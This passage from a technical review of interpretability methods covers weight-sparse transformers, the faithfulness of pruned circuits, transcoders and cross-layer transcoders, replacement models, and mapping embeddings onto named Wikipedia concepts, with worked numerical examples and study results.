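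Researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day of one person's time. One circuit tracks whether a variable named "current" is a set or a string. An attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns it a value, and a later head uses the name to find that place.

### Predicting a failure from the bracket counter

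A Python list ends with one closing square bracket, or two if it is the last item inside another list. To choose between one and two, the model first turns each opening bracket into a signal. An attention head in the second layer averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A head in the fourth layer then predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

An average is an unreliable way to count. Suppose the threshold is 0.15, with these made-up texts:

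| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, and the full, unpruned model made them. These correct predictions are better evidence than the circuit's low loss on its own task, because they were about the whole model on a kind of input that wasn't used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long nested lists.

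The bracket counter is less self-contained than the quotation circuit. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues omitted from their description some helper components that have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could have traced the counter without knowing which task to look for.

### The cost of sparse wiring

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power for training and use as a dense model of comparable capability. Part of the difference comes from the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the other circuits can do about 60 trillion. Training also computes updates for weights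 that are currently zero, because any of them might become nonzero again.

Better software could make sparse models of this kind more efficient, but Gao and colleagues think such models can never be as efficient as dense ones, even on specialised chips. They do not expect anyone to train a state-of-the-art model this way. They hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and they have begun training sparse models to mirror existing dense ones.

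There is also a trade-off between capability and circuit size. Setting more of a fixed number of weights to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both capability and circuit size, because there are more possible places for each connection and fewer connections per neuron. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. More training data improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

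A circuit is easier to read if it is small, and also if each node acts like a switch with two settings. Gao and colleagues tested how well the circuits worked when they forced every node to act this way. Models with more nonzero weights generally did better, although the results were noisy. Making the weights sparser can therefore produce smaller circuits whose nodes are harder to describe as on or off.

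### Limiting the active neurons instead

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) keep the weights dense but let only a few neurons be active at a time. Their main model has five layers, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. For every token, each MLP layer keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. This prevents a later LayerNorm from restoring the weak activations, as it can with SoLU, which only shrinks them.

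The model was trained on short children's stories. A separate language model described what each tested neuron responds to, then used that description to predict whether the neuron would fire on each of 20 new examples. The predictions were right 87% of the time for this model's neurons and 61% for those of an ordinary model with the same loss, where guessing would score 50%. Neurons in an ordinary model with just as many neurons scored 67%, so the gain comes mostly from the limit on activity rather than the extra neurons.

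The main model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions and fitted this formula to their losses:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the width of the MLP layer relative to the residual stream, and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss slightly, and making the layer about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. Whether this holds for large models is unknown.

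For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. For 14 of 15 other prompts, circuits of at most 50 neurons reached the same level, and the median was 12. This design makes the neurons readable, but the connections between them are as dense as before because each neuron still has a weight for every channel of the residual stream.

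### Do pruned circuits show what the model really does?

Circuit studies often use a score that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which argues that even ordinary models have circuits with few neurons, defines as

(circuit's performance − baseline) / (full model's performance − baseline),

where the baseline is the performance with every node ablated. Researchers call this score faithfulness, but it compares only outputs, so it is closer to what this field otherwise calls fidelity. A circuit can score a perfect 1 and still compute its answer differently from the full model.

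A 2026 replication of the OpenAI work found that this happens. Its author trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and pruned them for three tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the gap was narrower. Many of the circuits looked readable, but several tests suggested that they did not match the original computation.

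In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name, which took a circuit of about ten nodes. The author then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. These answers make no sense as completions, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave them over 95% of the time. Pruning can therefore create a behaviour that the full model does not have, just by choosing which nodes to switch off.

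Pruning also changed what some nodes did. One node was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the pruned model, with the opposite sign. In another circuit, a head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly over the sentence. The circuit still worked because its remaining value channels responded almost only to names, but this is not how the full model finds the name.

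The most serious failure was that many pruned circuits behaved differently from the full model on new inputs. The author used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the training sentences, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could either match the pronoun to the first name or choose the opposite gender from the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly have used the first rule. The author ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender sentences, as the second rule would.

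The replication's results may depend on how it deleted nodes. It set their values to zero instead of to their averages, because this usually produced smaller circuits. Its author later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although a circuit would then need about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues used averages, so their circuits may be less affected by these problems. They also acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's output with its output on random other text.

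According to the replication, the pruning algorithm is flawed, but that doesn't make sparse training a bad idea. Predictions from the bracket counter held for an unpruned model, which supports this distinction. The proposed repair is to find a better measure of faithfulness, change the pruning to optimise it, and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

The final LayerNorm may be part of the problem. Pruning makes the vectors smaller, and LayerNorm enlarges them again, so a few nodes can have a much greater effect than they did in the full model. Fixing the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits, which generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so this repair is not enough. A researcher who commented on the replication suggested also switching off random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit.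 When pruning determines exactly which nodes are switched off, the set can include important ones whose effects happen to cancel, and testing other subsets would make this harder.

Claims about whether two models share a circuit need similar care. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million weights to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, then compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections, sometimes barely more than by chance, but the overlap was high among the ten most important attention heads. Many heads had equal scores, however, and this high overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule.

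Their clearest causal result came from switching off nodes in a sparse model. Some nodes were in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. Switching these nodes off lowered accuracy on the combined proofs but largely preserved it on the simple ones.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual nonzero weights without pruning or hand-picked tasks. To find the text on which a weight matters, their program sets the weight to zero, records where the transformer's predictions change most, and shows those passages to a language model, which proposes about 100 short rules written as Python functions, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

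Two numbers show how good a rule is. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 and rises to 2.010 without the weight.

- Restoring the weight only where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.002. The rule accounts for 80% of the effect, so its recovery is 0.8.
- Restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply brings the loss down to 2.009. The other text accounts for 10% of the effect, so the inverse is 0.1.

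The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which is 0.8 here. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. Without the limit on tokens, the rule "always" would get a perfect recovery.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the OpenAI model, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight passes only if its average score over ten further samples of text is reliably high.

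| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Replication, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Replication, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is more boldly titled *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* and reports rates of 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. Those figures match the results of the single check on new text. The stricter check lowers all the rates but greatly widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. Part of the gap may arise because removing one weight from a dense model usually changes very little, which makes the weight's role hard to measure.

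A neuron's input weights can reveal distinctions that its overall activity doesn't show. For example, one neuron in the OpenAI model seems simply to detect numbers, but it has nine nonzero input weights, and the program found a separate rule for each, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it does then. The rates also vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stays the same. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zero weights are trivially interpretable, so most parameters of a sparse model have an explanation. But zero weights contribute nothing to the model's output, and 85% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model fail the strict test. Some of these may have a clear role that a short rule about nearby tokens cannot express,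 such as responding to any phrase that refers to a person.

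## Can parts of an existing model be swapped for readable ones?

Training a language model with sparse wiring takes a lot of compute, and it produces a new model instead of explaining one that people already use. Another approach takes less compute because it keeps the existing network and swaps only the parts that are hardest to read, usually the MLP layers. The resulting replacement model should behave like the original while letting a person trace more of its computation.

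### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal vectors in a more readable form, much as SPINE did for word vectors. It takes a vector h from inside the network, computes a much longer list of feature values z = ReLU(Uh + b), most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as ĥ = Dz + c. Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct h accurately from few features. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that one autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, of which about 12 million are ever active.

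A sparse autoencoder helps people see what a vector contains, but not what the next MLP layer does with it. The MLP's nonlinear function makes the effect of one feature depend on all the others. Transcoders, which Dunefsky and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid this problem by imitating the MLP layer itself. A transcoder reads the layer's input x and predicts the layer's output:

z = ReLU(Ux + b), TC(x) = Dz + c

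loss = |MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The connections between features are now easy to calculate. The direct contribution of feature i to feature j in a later layer is zᵢ × (Dᵢ · uⱼ), where zᵢ is the activation of i, Dᵢ is the direction that i writes to the residual stream, and uⱼ is the direction that j reads from it. If zᵢ is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, feature i adds 1.5 to the input of j. The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every prompt. But as Shi and colleagues stress, it describes the original model only to the extent that the transcoders imitate that model well.

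### What the sparsity penalty costs

As with sparse word vectors, training keeps a feature active only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. A higher λ therefore leaves fewer active features to examine, but they account for less of what the layer does.

The penalty also shrinks the values of the features that remain. If the correct value of a feature is 1, the value that minimises (1 − z)² + λz is 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the transcoder outputs 0.9. Newer designs reduce this shrinkage by penalising the number of active features more than their size.

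Researchers disagree about how transcoders compare with sparse autoencoders at the same level of sparsity. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good on GPT-2 small and two other models. The Gemma Scope team found them strictly worse in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Shi and colleagues point out that both teams mention differences in tuning as a possible explanation.

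### Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder

Successive layers of a transformer often strengthen the same feature, and separate transcoders then have to learn it again in every layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, let each feature read from one layer but write to that layer and all later ones. Their cross-layer transcoder works as follows:

1. At each layer k, it computes feature values a(k) = JumpReLU(W x(k)) from the residual stream x(k). JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise turns it into zero.
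2. It predicts the output of the MLP in layer ℓ by adding up what the features from that layer and all earlier ones write there: ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ W(k→ℓ) a(k), for k up to ℓ.
3. Training minimises the squared error |ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)|², summed over all layers, plus a penalty of λ tanh(c |Wᵢ| aᵢ) for each feature i. Here Wᵢ is one long vector that joins together everything the feature writes. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features.
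4. In the replacement model, the predictions ŷ take the place of the MLP outputs. The attention layers still run as before.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The table describes the largest transcoder for each model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
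| Active features per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take an estimated 3,800 hours or so on one H100 chip, much less compute than training a language model from scratch.

### The full and the local replacement model

The full replacement model runs on the transcoder's predictions alone. The replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same most likely next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. That is far better than chance, since the vocabulary contains thousands of tokens, but too low for anyone to use the replacement in place of the original.

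Ameisen and colleagues therefore do most of their analysis with a local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record where every attention head attends, the scaling factors in the normalisation layers, and the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They add these differences, called error terms, to the replacement model as constants and hold the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed. The local model's output on that prompt then exactly matches the original's.

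This exact match doesn't show that the transcoder is accurate, because the error term makes up for whatever the transcoder misses. Suppose an MLP outputs 10. If the transcoder predicts 8.7, the error term is 1.3. If a useless transcoder always predicts 0, the error term is 10, and the sum is still 10. The local model and the original can differ as soon as something changes. If a researcher switches off an earlier feature, the first transcoder's prediction might drop to 6. The error term stays at 1.3, so the local model gives 7.3, while the real MLP might give 5.

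The local model fixes attention and scaling to make the computation on one prompt easy to break down. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error terms. Researchers can draw these contributions as a graph and measure how much of it the error terms account for. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", they could trace 61% of the influence on the answer back to the prompt's tokens, compared with 37% when each layer had a separate transcoder. In both cases, the rest came from error terms, which have no explanation.

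To test whether a graph describes the original model, Ameisen and colleagues changed features inside that model and checked whether the effects matched the graph. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model gave 98 instead of 95, as if it had taken the last digit from 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although taking the last digit from 6 + 6 would give 92.

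Across 20 prompts on the 18-layer model, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. These tests are more lenient than they sound, because Ameisen and colleagues usually change whole groups of features, choose the range of layers where the effect is largest, and often have to set features well below zero to change the answer. They also note that the method almost guarantees the direct effect of one feature on the next, so only effects further along the path are informative.

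The graph also doesn't explain how the attention patterns formed, because it holds them fixed. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature that is active after the letter B. It does not show how the model selected B as the correct option, because that step happened through attention.

### Reconstructing a layer and reproducing behaviour

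A transcoder can reconstruct a layer's output well and still change what the model does. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. The first is 10 or −10, and no later layer uses it. The second is 1 or −1 and determines the answer. A transcoder that copies only the first number captures 99% of the variance, but the model's answers become no better than chance. Copying only the second number leaves the answers unchanged, even though it captures just 1% of the variance.

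Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues on a real network, in which an ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 features for a cluster around one high-variance direction. Removing that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. When the training objective included the model's final predictions and later activations, the autoencoder used only two features for that direction.

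In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) got a similar result without learning new features. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the most active of the original neurons for each token, set the rest to zero and trained a single linear map to correct the layer's output. This reconstructed the layer much less accurately than transcoders did, but the model's predictions were closer to the original's. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they trained the linear map partly on those predictions, whereas ordinary transcoders learn only to reconstruct the layer's output.

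Errors also build up when many layers are swapped at once. The transcoder for the 18-layer model replaces 17 MLP layers. If swapping any one of them left the top prediction unchanged on 96% of prompts, and the failures were independent, swapping all 17 would leave it unchanged on 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%, of prompts. But the failures aren't independent. The transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, while in the full replacement model its later layers receive activations that earlier errors have altered.

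Ameisen and colleagues measured a related effect by making the same small change in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They matched much less well over further layers, especially in size. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct the layers better, did slightly worse on this test.

### Why reported agreement ranges from 50% to 98.7%

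Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, which studies how Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts about a user. They used a separate transcoder for each layer. The replacement model's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time for the 0.6-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, and 97.3% of the time for two models of intermediate size. There were 50 prompts for each of three tasks, so 98.7% corresponds to 148 matches out of 150.

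Part of the difference comes from the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, because they considered the others boring. Small errors can easily change such predictions. If the top token has a probability of 40% and the second 35%, their logits differ by only 0.13, so an error of 0.5 in that difference can reverse their order. If the probabilities are 95% and 2%, the logits differ by 3.9 and the same error can't reverse the order. Mao and colleagues used prompts with a rigid format, such as one where the answer must be ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE, so the model's predictions were probably more confident.

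The two studies may also have measured different things. Mao and colleagues trace circuits with a local replacement model, but they don't say whether their agreement test included the error terms. If it did, agreement should be perfect apart from rounding, however bad the transcoders are. The predicted probabilities were also nearly identical, which would be surprising for a model that ran on transcoder outputs alone in all 28 or more layers.

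They found no circuit for extracting facts in the smallest model, and they cite the 98.7% as proof that poor transcoders did not cause this result. The figure supports this only if they calculated it without the error terms.

### The same output from a different mechanism

Even a transcoder with no error on its training data may compute its output differently from the original layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random lists learns the same solution.

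Olah then made one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detects this list and outputs the whole answer. The original layer has no such feature. It appears in the transcoder because the sparsity penalty favours using fewer active features, and the memorised answer needs only one while the normal method needs three.

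The transcoder can also give wrong outputs on other inputs. Suppose the extra feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to each of the first three outputs. For (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). For (0.9, 1, 1) the original layer gives (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A researcher who trusted the transcoder would conclude that the layer had memorised an example and that its first output depends on all three inputs.

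Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the example, the original's Jacobian has zeros wherever an output doesn't depend on an input, and the memorising feature makes some of those zeros nonzero. Adding a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians removed the feature but slightly distorted some of the others. Computing the full Jacobian for a large model would take too much computation, but comparing the effects of random small changes gives the same penalty on average.

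Olah calls these results very preliminary. He also argues that the damage is likely to be limited in practice because each transcoder imitates a single layer. The replacement therefore has to match the original's internal state after every layer, which rules out most alternative methods. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this constraint, since a feature can write to layers far beyond the one it reads.

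### Skipping intermediate steps

Ameisen and colleagues designed cross-layer features to shorten the paths in their graphs. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from the prompt to the answer has 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The graph from the separate transcoders contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merges into features in the first layer. It also contains Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other in turn. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfaithful if the original model works that way.

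Researchers later tested this on a network whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew how it worked. It takes four yes/no inputs and computes whether exactly one of the first two is true and exactly one of the last two is true. Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer. The transcoder's graph therefore shows a single lookup step, although the network computes the answer in two steps.

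The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating everything a feature writes. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to one layer and another of length 1 to the next, the concatenated vector has length √2, or about 1.41, so the second vector adds much less to the penalty than the first. Activating a separate feature in the second layer would add the full amount again.

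A network with only 16 possible inputs is unusually easy to replace with a lookup table, but the evidence from real models is less clear. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder used more than three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders used similar numbers across layers.

The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Separate transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect in an invented licence, so they seem to belong to a general mechanism. The cross-layer transcoder had no such features, and its explanation suggests that the model had memorised the text. Nobody knows the model's true circuit, so this doesn't prove that the cross-layer version is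 wrong.

One proposed fix is to add up the lengths for each layer separately, so that writing to two layers is penalized twice as much as writing to one. A researcher who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers. Another proposed fix is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would also make training take less compute.

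### Neurons in disguise

Researchers train transcoders mainly because individual neurons are hard to interpret. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported that many transcoder features are nearly copies of individual neurons. They examined 13 public transcoders, each of which imitates a single layer of a Gemma, Qwen or Llama model with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same neuron.

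In the later layers, neuron features account for about half or more of all feature activity. Within the Gemma family, this share grows with model size, from 58% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Neuron features make up only 6% and 37% of the features in those two models, but they are active far more often than the others. They are rare in early layers.

The remaining features seem less closely tied to the original model than the neuron features. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real MLP's. The neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, while the remaining features gave only about 0.05.

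Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Of the million features in one transcoder, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron features. The original layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activity separately, so the far larger dictionary added few stable features. In one type of transcoder, many of the unmatched features had hardly moved from their random starting directions, but in another type most active features had moved a lot.

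The neuron features are also important to model performance. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the features corresponding to 28 known arithmetic neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Transcoder features still isolate some concepts better than single neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 76% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but harder when weakly active. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", the transcoder combined two to four ambiguous neurons into a clean feature for the colour. It is uncertain how far the original model uses such combined features.

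The results apply to transcoders that imitate one layer at a time. For cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski have only preliminary evidence from two small models. In those models, features that relied more on writing to later layers resembled neurons less. They also compared mechanisms through the effects of very small changes, so larger interventions might give different results. Researchers studying a model's later layers should at least try its original neurons first, since these need no training and are already part of the model.

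### Bridges to a weight-sparse model

In their work on weight-sparse transformers, OpenAI researchers couple two whole models instead of swapping layers. They train a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connect the two with bridges, one before each attention or MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's by applying a linear map and then keeping only the largest values. A decoder translates them back with another linear map.

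Training combines the sparse model's ordinary next-token loss with three further terms:

- a reconstruction term, which penalises inaccurate translations in either direction;
- a dense-to-sparse term, for which a computation starts in the dense model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the sparse one;
- a sparse-to-dense term, for which it crosses the other way.

The last two penalise any difference between the mixed computation's predictions and the dense model's, which trains the sparse model to match the dense one at each step as well as in its final output.

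The team tested the bridges by steering the dense model on two coding tasks. In one, the model has to close a quotation mark. In the other, it has to predict whether a line ends with a colon, as after "while True", or without one, as after "return True". For each task, they picked a node in the sparse model that represents the relevant distinction, changed its value and used the decoder to translate the change into the dense model's activations. Both times, the dense model's predictions shifted in the intended direction.

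These tests support the claim that a readable node in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that affects the dense model. They don't show that the dense model computes its answer with the same circuit, since two models can represent the same distinction but compute it differently. A bridge also needs a sparse model that performs about as well as the dense one, so the large amount of compute required for sparse training limits this method too.

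## When is it better to keep the original model and explain it?

The methods so far all change or replace the model in use, but an organisation may have good reasons to keep it as it is. The original may perform better than a transparent substitute. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that transparent models cannot adequately handle many interesting real problems, and cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Training a new model also takes time and money, and other software may depend on the old one's outputs.

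The third reason is that an audit of a transparent copy can miss discrimination by the original model. Suppose a lender's opaque model decides 100,000 applications a year, and the copy agrees with it on 95% of them. The 5,000 disagreements could all involve one group of applicants. If that group made 10,000 applications, the copy would be wrong about the original model's decisions on half of them.

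These reasons are not equally good. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* points out that companies have already invested heavily in opaque models, so they have an incentive to market explanations as an alternative to transparency. It makes sense to explain a model now if it is already in use, but that is a weak reason to keep it.

### Mapping embeddings onto named concepts

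Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, set out to understand an original model without replacing it. Their method requires no training, only a model that turns text into vectors:

1. Choose a set of named concepts, such as Wikipedia's categories.
2. Give each concept's name to the model, which returns a vector ĉᵢ for it.
3. Give the model the text of interest, which returns a vector l.
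4. Compute the cosine between l and every ĉᵢ. The list of cosines is the new, readable vector.

The "viruses" coordinate, for instance, measures how close the model places a text to the word "viruses". Wikipedia has too many categories to use them all. The graph that Simhi and Markovitch built has 37 at the top level, 706 at the second and 3,467 at the third. Their program starts with the top 37, finds the one that best matches a sample of relevant texts, adds the most suitable of its subcategories, and repeats until it has enough concepts, usually 768.

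The table shows how three sentence-embedding models represent "FC Barcelona". The two middle columns give cosines between the original vectors for "FC Barcelona" and two other phrases.

| Model | "Miami Dolphins" | "politics in Spain" | Top three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.42 | 0.57 | government of Spain, Spanish people, Catalan culture |
| SRoBERTa | 0.40 | 0.30 | teams, sport by city, saints |
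| ST5 | 0.79 | 0.75 | team sports, sports teams, people in sports by organization |

SBERT places the club nearer to Spanish politics than to an American football team, as its top concepts suggest. A developer of a search engine for sports news could conclude that SBERT may be a poor choice.

To test the mapping, Simhi and Markovitch trained one classifier on a model's original vectors and another on the concept vectors, then measured how often the two agreed. With nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training texts, agreement ranged from 75% to 98% across seven topic-classification tasks. On the worst task, accuracy fell from 86.9% with the original vectors to 78.9% with the concept vectors, so the concept vectors leave out some information. This makes the explanation incomplete but doesn't hurt users, because the original vectors stay in use.

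Simhi and Markovitch point out that a worthless method could pass this test. If someone named each original coordinate after a random English word, the two classifiers would agree perfectly because the numbers would be the same, but the names would mean nothing.

They therefore ran a second test, in which three graduate students saw only a document's top three concepts and guessed which of two classes it belonged to. They compared the students' majority answer with that of a classifier trained on the original vectors. For most tasks, they picked ten documents the classifier got right and ten it got wrong, so a person who always named the correct class would agree with it only half the time. The students agreed with a random forest on 85% and 80% of documents in two news datasets and on 65% in two other datasets. The higher scores suggest that the concepts reflect the classifier's mistakes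 as well as the document's topic. The 65% scores could easily be due to chance, because the test used at most 20 documents per dataset.

The mapping shows where a model places a text, but not how the model computed that position. Strange results are also hard to interpret. For the word "government", the concepts "transport", "medicine" and "corruption" rose from low ranks in BERT's first layer to the top in its last. Either BERT represents the word oddly, or the mapping works badly on averaged token vectors, which Simhi and Markovitch used here and list as a limitation.

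### Concept layers in a finished model

Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, build a similar mapping into the network itself, so that people can also adjust the concepts. In a sentence-embedding model with six layers, they inserted a concept layer between the fifth and the sixth:

1. The concept layer multiplies the vector l from the fifth layer, which has 384 numbers, by a matrix M. The rows of M are the vectors of 100 Wikipedia categories, so Ml has one score per concept.
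2. It multiplies these scores by the pseudo-inverse M† to get back to 384 numbers. The sixth layer receives M†Ml instead of l.
3. A short round of training teaches the sixth layer to reproduce the original model's vectors from this reduced input. The first five layers stay fixed, because the concept vectors in M come from them.

The design keeps only the part of l that the concepts can express. With two concepts, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the vector (2, 1, 5) would become (2, 1, 0). Unlike a post-hoc concept bottleneck, which predicts a label directly from the concepts, this design still outputs an ordinary embedding that other software can use. Training took less than eight hours on one chip.

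The table gives results for concepts chosen without a particular task in mind. Bidusa and Markovitch either trained a new classifier on the modified model's embeddings or reused the classifier trained on the original model's embeddings. All figures are percentages.

| | News topics | Yelp reviews | DBpedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, accuracy | 91.6 | 90.8 | 98.3 |
| Concept layer, new classifier, accuracy | 91.8 | 90.4 | 98.4 |
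| Concept layer, new classifier, agreement with original | 95.6 | 94.3 | 98.9 |
| Concept layer, old classifier, accuracy | 90.9 | 87.7 | 98.1 |
| Concept layer, old classifier, agreement with original | 95.9 | 91.5 | 98.9 |

With a new classifier, accuracy hardly changes, but some individual predictions do. Because Yelp reviews are either positive or negative, these figures imply that nearly a third of the modified model's mistakes are ones the original did not make. Some of these may come from training a new classifier. Reusing the old classifier lowers accuracy on Yelp by three points, or by about one point if the program chooses the concepts to suit Yelp reviews. An organisation that adds a concept layer therefore has a slightly different model and needs to test it again.

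Bidusa and Markovitch also lowered the score of the concept "economy" and found reviews whose classification changed from negative to positive, including a complaint about a $7.25 margarita. They call this a proof of concept. A handful of examples is too few to tell whether the change also affects reviews that have nothing to do with prices.

### Rudin's dilemma

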